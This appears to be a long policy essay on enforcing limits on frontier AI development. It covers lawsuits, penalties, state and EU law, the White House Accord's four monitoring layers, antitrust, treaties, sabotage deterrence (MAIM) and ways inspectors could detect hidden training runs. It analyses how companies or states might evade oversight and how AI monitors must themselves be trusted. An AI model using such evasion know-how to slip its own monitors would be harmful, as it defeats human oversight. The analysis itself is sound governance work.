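The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004 the law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. These four say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That argument has a decent chance, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna.

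The claim about hacking is the easiest to judge, since a court can find out what happened and apply laws against unauthorized access. But an order against hacking would not require a freeze. To justify stopping all more capable systems, the nonprofits need a broader theory, so they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety.

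In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court explained that judges decide whether an interference is unreasonable by comparing the social utility of an activity with the gravity of the harm it causes. Applying this test to frontier AI would require one judge in San Francisco to decide how much risk of catastrophe the benefits justify.

The nonprofits rely heavily on the executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. In the complaint, they call such odds "terrifying and intolerably high", Athrappully reports. The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't settle whether the odds are intolerable. Amodei evidently thinks the odds justify continuing with care.

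The companies may argue that a court is the wrong place to decide this. In 2025, a Hawaii resident sued OpenAI to keep its products out of the state until the company could show that they were safe. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. California judges can also decline unfair competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy. Waldron's argument supports the companies, since nobody elected the judge to set the world's tolerance for AI risk.

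Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, answers that the suit asks the court only to apply existing law, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. The nonprofits also don't expect a ruling to settle everything. Irreplaceable wants a court to act while it presses the new Congress to freeze development and Washington to negotiate an agreement with Beijing, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*. The case for a temporary order is much better than the case for a permanent one, because a temporary order would leave the choice to Congress.

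If the nonprofits won, the companies could appeal, or ask the judge to change the order when the facts changed. They could dispute what "more capable" means, for instance if a new model was better at biology and worse at programming. They could also ask the legislature or the voters to change the law. Voters changed the rule on who may sue through a ballot measure in 2004, and in 2006 the California Supreme Court applied the new rule to cases already under way. A loss for the nonprofits might not settle the dispute either, since a judge could dismiss the case because this particular law didn't apply, without ruling on the risk.

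Other plaintiffs are asking courts to settle parts of the same dispute. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI, partly to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If a judge's order used that wording, someone would have to decide which humans' values counted.

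Four paying subscribers to AI services are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down after Amodei's September essay and that this would leave customers with worse products for their money, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceX's AI business separate itself from a proposed class action over the companies' collaboration, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026).

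The subscribers and the nonprofits could both win, because an antitrust law can forbid companies from agreeing to slow down while a court orders each one to stop. They want opposite things from AI but partly agree on who should decide. The subscribers' lawyer warns against leaving safety to private agreements between the companies, and the subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress to regulate AI.

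## How limits are enforced against firms

A limit on AI development would do little if companies found it cheaper to ignore, but governments have powers over companies that they lack over other countries. In the United States, for example, federal agents with a warrant can search a data center, and a judge can jail the people who run it.

### From a demand for documents to dissolution

The main tools, from mildest to most severe, need different things to work.

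| Tool | What officials do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for documents | Make a company hand over test results or training records | Enough knowledge to ask for the right ones, and a penalty for lying |
| Inspection | Enter offices or data centers and examine models | Legal access and technically skilled staff |
| Fine | Take money after a violation | Proof, and a sum larger than the company's gain |
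| Injunction | Get a court to order the company to stop | An order clear enough for a judge to tell whether the company obeyed |
| Loss of license | Withdraw permission to train or sell models | A law that forbids the work without a license |
| Prosecution of managers | Seek prison sentences | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of what a particular person did and knew |
| Dissolution | End the company's legal existence | A court willing to do it, and someone to take charge of the models |

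Licensing can work before anything goes wrong. It requires a company to show that it meets the conditions, whereas officials have to show that a company broke a rule before they can fine it.

Losing a license can also destroy a company without a dissolution order. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. Nearly all of its about 28,000 employees in the United States had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

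The Sanders and Casar bill would enforce its limits through both prison and dissolution. But a dissolved AI company would leave behind models that a buyer could run again, so a court would also have to decide who should keep or destroy them.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company gains G by breaking a limit and pays F if officials catch it, which happens with probability p. If the company cares only about money, the penalty deters it when

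p × F > G

Suppose an illegal training run would give a company a three-month lead worth $2 billion. The company has $50 billion in annual turnover, and its license to operate is worth $100 billion in future profits.

| Penalty | F | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Fine of 3 percent of turnover | $1.5 billion | None is high enough |
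| Loss of the license | $100 billion | More than 2 percent |

Even if officials were certain to catch the company, it would still net $1.999 billion after paying the fixed fine, or $500 million after paying the larger one.

This assumes that the company keeps its lead after officials catch it. If they can make it delete the model in time, it gains only when they miss the violation, and the condition becomes

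p × F > (1 − p) × G

The 3 percent fine then deters if the chance of detection is above about 57 percent, while the $1 million fine would still deter only if that chance were above 99.9 percent.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed using customers' photos. But deleting a frontier model might not remove all the advantage a firm gained from building it, because engineers would remember what they had learned and the model might already have helped design its successor.

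Financial penalties may also fail to deter an executive who expects the first superintelligence to determine the world's future, since that executive would value the lead at far more than $2 billion. Prison might still work, because a company can't serve a sentence for its managers. In 2017 a US judge sentenced the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years for helping to hide that the company's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

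### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI stops a company from training a more capable model.

| Law | Main duties | Can it stop a model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Regulators can restrict or recall one that is on the EU market | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
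| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU law goes furthest beyond disclosure. Developers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave) and reduce the risks they find, according to the Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it, according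 to its *Article 92* page. The Commission's *Article 93* page also lists the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines apply to negligent as well as deliberate violations, and to companies that refuse access or supply misleading information, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page.

These powers mostly begin when a company brings a model to market. The Act excludes models used only for research and development before that point, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A company can't avoid the Act just by keeping a model with systemic risk for internal processes, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But the Act covers putting a system into service in the EU, so it probably wouldn't apply to a company that used a new model only in California to design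 its successor.

In July the EU amended the Act and gave its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, stronger powers. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) lets officials inspecting a company enter its premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also charge the company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it resists. These powers apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, and officials can enter only premises inside the EU. For the company in the example, the daily charge would be at most $6.8 million, while each day of its lead is worth about $22 million.

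An order to withdraw a product could cost a firm more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects such corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Office has started by requesting information. It sent its first binding requests on 29 August, some of them about model security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

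California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Their strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP. California can fine a company that breaks its own published safety framework, which comes close to a binding limit. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

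The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It does require the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will add independent audits at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

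### Whether Washington can override the states

The White House wants Congress to preempt much of state AI regulation. Its March framework said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Congress has not passed such a law, and a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

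The administration has used other kinds of pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 arguing that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. A state may therefore weaken its law even if the federal government has no power to override it.

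In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, licensed auditors with full access would have checked the largest developers every six months, and each violation would have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). One violation lasting the whole three months in the example would cost at most about $90 million, less than a twentieth of the gain.

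Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan has since proposed that federal rules set only a minimum, which would let states keep stricter laws.

### The White House Accord as a test of self-policing

Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is meant to set up four layers of control:

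1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

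The accord contains no penalties, and Business Standard points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

On 3 December the companies received deadlines, with no set consequence for missing them. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

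Self-policing can have some force because a company whose models attack other businesses may lose customers, and the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. The day after the signing, the agency disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain their models and report incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary on the accord.

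The same commentary argues that every frontier lab already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If so, the summer's break-ins happened despite most of the four layers. Basu also recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety concerns staff had raised months before the break-ins. More warnings would not have helped much there, but the board committee might have if the warnings had gone to directors willing to overrule management.

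Each company can choose its own auditors, so hiring them by December 31 will prove little. It would mean more if an auditor published serious criticism of a company, or if a company delayed a profitable model because of its auditor's findings. Even perfect compliance wouldn't limit development, because the accord sets no level of capability or risk at which a company must stop.

The administration's new AI task force has no announced role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. However, its charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

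### How officials would find out

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). A duty to report incidents helps only once the company knows about them. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, so the law would not have shortened the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to discover the attack.

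Outsiders can sometimes check whether a firm is complying. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, where the cheating software didn't hide them. They could do this because the cars were on sale to the public. Nobody outside an AI lab can test a prototype that the company never releases, so detecting a violation there takes someone inside the lab.

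Embedded evaluators could watch a company's training runs and its internal use of new models as they happened, whereas an audit every six months could come after the company had already benefited from a three-month lead. To raise p, evaluators need the right to report what they see to the government, and the company must not be able to dismiss them for it.

Employees know even more, and a training run on 50,000 chips is hard to hide from the staff who keep it running. A few researchers, however, might quietly use a new model before its waiting period ended. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous inbox that lets it ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning their identity.

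Neither pays whistleblowers for information, although American financial regulators do. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a $1.5 billion fine would bring an award of $150 million to $450 million, but a $1 million fine would bring at most $300,000, which might not tempt an engineer who could lose company stock worth millions.

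Suppose audits have a chance a of catching a violation, evaluators a chance e and whistleblowers a chance w. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of detection is

p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − e) × (1 − w)

If, for illustration, audits have a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation, whistleblowers 30 percent and evaluators 50 percent, then adding whistleblowers to audits raises the probability of detection, p, from 20 to 44 percent, and adding evaluators as well raises it to 72 percent. That is above the 57 percent at which a 3 percent fine, combined with deleting the model, would deter the company in the example. The real figure would probably be lower, because a company that can deceive its auditors is also more likely to deceive its evaluators.

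Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may start to see things its way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of large banks. Beim found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, tries to prevent this by moving them after seven years at most. An AI law could do the same, with shorter postings because the field changes fast.

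### Companies that can leave, or that governments need

A company could move its training to a country without limits. That would be hard for an American developer if Congress applied its limits to US companies abroad, because the developer would also have to move its headquarters and many of its staff, and would still need American permission to export advanced chips. Moving wouldn't avoid New York's law, which applies to models operating in the state wherever the developer is based. But the company could stop serving New York and continue the training.

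Governments also depend on these companies for expertise. Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force, has cited finance as an example, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. But before the 2008 crisis, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and many turned out to have far too little.

A government that relies on a company's products may hesitate to punish it severely. In 2012 the US Justice Department settled with the bank HSBC for $1.9 billion over failures that let drug cartels launder money, and did not take the bank to trial. The attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators the next year that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because it might damage the economy. If c is the chance that a government carries out its threat after detecting a violation, the original condition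 becomes

p × c × F > G

With a 72 percent chance of detection, the threat to revoke a $100 billion license deters a company if the chance that the government would follow through is more than about 3 percent. A company would have to be nearly certain that the government was bluffing to break the limits, but one whose models ran military systems might well be that certain.

Foreign governments can make a regulator less likely to fine a firm. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The European Commission has to consider American retaliation when deciding whether to fine an American AI company.

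### When slowing down together breaks the law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise between rivals to develop AI more slowly can look like an agreement to limit output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns.

Firms that agree not to compete can violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in an industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

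Antitrust regulators have good reason to be strict, because AI companies could call a pact a safety measure while using it to avoid spending money on safety. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

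The subscribers suing four AI companies over an alleged slowdown pact still have to prove that one existed. Their complaint cites 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). American courts don't treat similar behavior alone as proof of an agreement. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A company doesn't need an exemption for anything it does alone, and probably doesn't need one for much joint safety research, but a shared schedule for holding back models is much riskier.

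The penalties are badly matched, since a company could risk far more by agreeing with its rivals to slow down than by hiding a safety incident from the state of New York. Prosecutors usually save criminal charges for plain cartels such as price-fixing, but a company convicted under the Sherman Act can be fined up to $100 million, its managers can get up to ten years in prison, and customers who sue can win three times their losses.

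Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of the problem. One law limits the damages companies can owe over joint research they register, but doesn't make every agreement between them legal. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A president could try to use the act for an AI slowdown without waiting for Congress, though lawyers would argue over whether holding back AI counts as national defense.

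## How limits are enforced against states

If an American AI company breaks a limit set by Congress, a judge can fine it and send its managers to prison. Nobody can do that to the American government if it breaks a treaty. Most international courts can hear a case only against a state that has accepted their jurisdiction, and none has police to carry out a judgment.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbors. The United States, which had stopped taking part in the case the year before, vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Britain, China, France and Russia hold the same veto. In 2016 a tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. China declared the ruling void, although it had joined the treaty that gave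 the tribunal its authority.

A treaty on frontier AI would therefore depend on what other governments could do to the United States or China without a court's help.

### Penalties without a police force

The simplest penalty is reciprocity, in which one side stops complying if the other does. If China trained a model above an agreed cap, the United States could restart its own large training runs. The threat is credible because American companies would be eager to carry it out. But carrying it out would bring back the race the treaty was meant to stop, and a country with no frontier developer would have no large training runs to restart.

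A government that cheats on an agreement may lose others' trust, but only once it is caught, and the distrust may not extend to other kinds of agreement. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so one that breaks a security agreement may still find plenty of trading partners.

Sanctions, which cut off trade, finance or technology, work best against a country that can't retaliate. In November 2026, China threatened countermeasures after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China could retaliate by withholding minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

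The United States has also used up some of its leverage over China by already withholding Nvidia's best chips. The best one that Chinese companies can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier product, and they are ordering few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington could still offer better chips in return for inspections.

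International law also permits countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that become lawful as a response to another state's breach. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a countermeasure must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, stay in proportion to the injury, end when the breach ends and not involve force. In 1978, for example, after France blocked a Pan Am service to Paris, the United States ordered a halt to some Air France flights, and arbitrators found that it had been entitled to do so. If a state broke an AI treaty, others could suspend their own obligations to it under a trade or aviation agreement. Countermeasures are a weak form of enforcement because each government decides for itself whether a breach has occurred, and if it is wrong, its own response is illegal.

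In *Outcasting* (2011), the law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued that law can work without a police force, and that international law mostly enforces its rules by excluding those who break them from the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, so it declared serious offenders outlaws and forbade anyone to help them. The WTO can't stop a member from breaking trade rules, but it can let the injured country withdraw trade benefits from that member.

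In 2009 the WTO allowed Brazil to retaliate against American cotton subsidies. The United States agreed to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year and kept most of the subsidies for several more years. The threat of retaliation cost a great power money but did not quickly change its policy. The United States later blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

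In an AI agreement, the benefits might be chips, cloud computing, market access and shared safety research. Outcasting would be much less effective if the excluded country could join a rival club, and two such clubs are already forming. According to The Standard, the American-led Pax Silica has grown to 26 signatories and China's World AI Cooperation Organization to 37 members, with Kazakhstan in both. Neither club is likely to expel the country that leads it.

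### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments threaten to stop a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

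Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and as a last resort bomb data centers. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this balance already largely exists, since data centers are hard to protect. To make it more stable, they want governments to be clear about how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to rule out a bid for dominance.

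The main advantage of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it doesn't require states to sign a treaty. It also addresses the case where reciprocity fails because the cheating state would win before any other state could catch up.

Timing is a much bigger problem for sabotage than for nuclear deterrence. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, and the victim could retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and a government may not know how close that is. If it waits too long, the rival succeeds, but if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

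Sabotage may also delay a program only briefly. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret nuclear weapons program. The Stuxnet computer worm probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer that kept a copy of a half-trained model elsewhere could resume training it on other chips.

A written limit would make the threat of sabotage or bombing more useful, because without one each government has to guess which training run its rival would treat as a bid for dominance. A treaty could set the same limit for both. It could also make some mild forms of sabotage lawful as countermeasures, which a state may take only in response to a breach of an existing rule. Bombing would still need another legal basis, such as the disputed claim of self-defense in MIRI's draft.

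### Cheating, confusion and incapacity

Penalties make sense if states break treaties on purpose. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly sign treaties they intend to keep and rarely cheat deliberately. Most breaches, they argued, have other causes. The text may be ambiguous, or the government may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or need more time to change its laws and industries.

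A state could breach an AI treaty because the rules are unclear or because it lacks the expertise to carry them out. French officials might leave out the compute used to train a teacher model while American officials counted it, so the same training run would be legal in one country's view and illegal in the other's. A poor country might have no engineers able to inspect a data center. Sanctions wouldn't teach officials how to count compute, and for breaches like these Chayes and Chayes recommended clearer rules, regular reports, technical help and discussion.

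In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high, but argued that this was because most treaties require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would do without it. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so larger penalties are needed to deter them.

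Perfect compliance with a loose compute cap would provide almost no evidence that states would comply with a strict one. Every government could sign a cap of 10³⁰ FLOP and keep it for years without inspections, because the 50,000-chip cluster in the first section's example would need more than 600 years to reach that level. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would force the United States and China to stop training runs that their companies already carry out for profit.

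It is hard to tell from the historical record who is right, because governments choose which treaties to sign. Compliance would be high if states were honest, but also if they avoided promises that would be hard to keep. For an AI treaty, each side is probably right about different members. Most countries have no frontier developer and little to gain by cheating, so their breaches would usually come from confusion or incapacity. The United States and China would be giving up something they badly want, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument applies to them.

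### When restraint pays

Game theorists ask when two rivals will keep an agreement that nobody can force them to keep. Suppose that every three months, two governments each decide whether to respect a cap. In each period a government gets

- **T** if it cheats while the other respects the cap
- **R** if both respect it
- **P** if neither does

Each government respects the cap until it catches the other cheating, and then abandons it for good. In each period, a government receives T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, and P if both have abandoned the cap, where T is larger than R and R is larger than P. L is the number of periods before cheating is detected. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. If each period is a quarter and δ is 0.9, a government values a benefit next quarter at 90 percent of the same benefit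 now.

Adding up all future periods, restraint is worth R / (1 − δ). Cheating brings T for L periods and P from then on, which is worth

[T × (1 − δᴸ) + P × δᴸ] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual defection, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5.

| Periods before detection | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
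|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | About 0.71 |
| 4 | About 0.84 |
| 8 | About 0.92 |

With a discount factor of 0.5 and detection after one period, restraint and cheating are both worth 6 to the government, so it is just willing to hold back. If detection takes four periods, cheating is worth 9.5, while restraint is still worth 6.

The discount factor reflects a government's patience, but it also falls when the government thinks the contest might soon end. Suppose a government would otherwise value next quarter at 95 percent of this one, but sees a 20 percent chance each quarter that somebody will build a superintelligence and make the cap irrelevant. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. With the same payoffs, restraint would hold if detection took two quarters but not three.

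Faster detection also allows milder penalties. Abandoning a treaty forever is too harsh a response to a breach that may have been an honest counting error. If both governments have a discount factor of 0.9 and detection takes one quarter, threatening to suspend the cap for two quarters is enough to deter cheating. If detection takes four quarters, the suspension has to last eight. A treaty with good inspectors can therefore treat some breaches as Chayes and Chayes would.

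The payoffs are invented, and no government could put exact numbers on them. The condition also omits the harm to the honest side while the other cheats. That harm doesn't change the cheater's decision, but it may determine whether the honest side signs.

### Why a decisive lead breaks the condition

In this model, a government that gets caught returns to an equal race, worth 1 per period. But a state that had trained models in secret for a year would restart the race ahead. If its lead made the race worth 2 per period, the right-hand side would rise to two-thirds, and a four-period delay would require a discount factor of about 0.90. If the lead made the race worth 3, as much as mutual restraint, the right-hand side would be 1. A government that values the present even slightly more than the future could not meet that condition, even if its rival caught it after a single period.

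A superintelligence that obeyed its owner might give a lead of this kind. If it could disable a rival's weapons or data centers, the rival could not retaliate, so detection would have to come before the system was finished. Growing chip stocks make early detection harder because, as in Gan's model, they shorten the time a country needs to catch up in secret.

If leaders shared the treaty campaigners' view that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would value T below R and have no reason to cheat. This reasoning does not apply to governments that expect a superintelligence to obey them. Evidence about whether people can control such a system might therefore improve compliance as much as better inspections would.

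### What inspectors can find

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for one country to check another's compliance. Inspectors could immediately visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. In future, chips might report their own location by answering signals from several servers around the world, with the delay in each reply showing roughly how far the chip was from that server. Chips would first need much better protection against tampering.

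Neither method detects undeclared data centers, so Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for hidden buildings. Few factories make the chips, and developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. An operator could keep a register of all its computing work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work in a data center that both countries trust. The operator would then have to show that too little unexplained computing time remains for a forbidden training run.

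The lower the limit, the more of a data center's computation inspectors have to account for. A data center with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 percent of that computation, compared with about 68 percent for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A strict cap is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, and it is also more tempting to break.

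Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is a promising alternative. For instance, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data center. A company could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but using them in a large training run would be very inefficient. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the company's code.

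Research is harder to check than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check it and cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Inspectors could check every large run on monitored chips for techniques that nobody knew before the treaty. A secret laboratory might still discover such a technique, but it would struggle to use it at scale.

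| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Chips that leave a declared site | Chips that nobody declared |
| Checking how chips are used | A large training run in a monitored data center | A run somewhere else, or a small experiment |
| Automated review of a company's code | Forbidden research in the company's declared work | Work that staff do on other machines |
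| Testing models | An unexplained jump in ability | A model that its owner keeps hidden |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | A secret project that many people know about | A very small or highly automated project |

According to Scher, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best at finding secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If each person on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year. If ten people supervised AI systems that did the rest of the work, the chance would be about 10 percent.

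Automating research therefore weakens the most reliable method. Once AI can do most research, a violator will need chips but no longer skilled people, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. AI could also help inspectors, for example by reading millions of lines of code and reporting only the violations, but someone would have to make sure that the reviewing system was trustworthy.

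Most of the technical methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey still needed years of development. They think physical access could often replace the missing technology, so governments could start monitoring sooner if they let foreign inspectors in. Scher is less sure about research restrictions and warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression. On present evidence, a very large training run looks detectable within months, whereas small-scale research may never be. If a treaty relied on research bans, violations of those bans would take much longer to detect.

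### When a government stands behind a firm

Fines, licenses and prison sentences deter companies only if their own government wants to use them. A company would have little reason to fear its regulator if the government shielded it to get the model, owned it, or had secretly ordered the training run.

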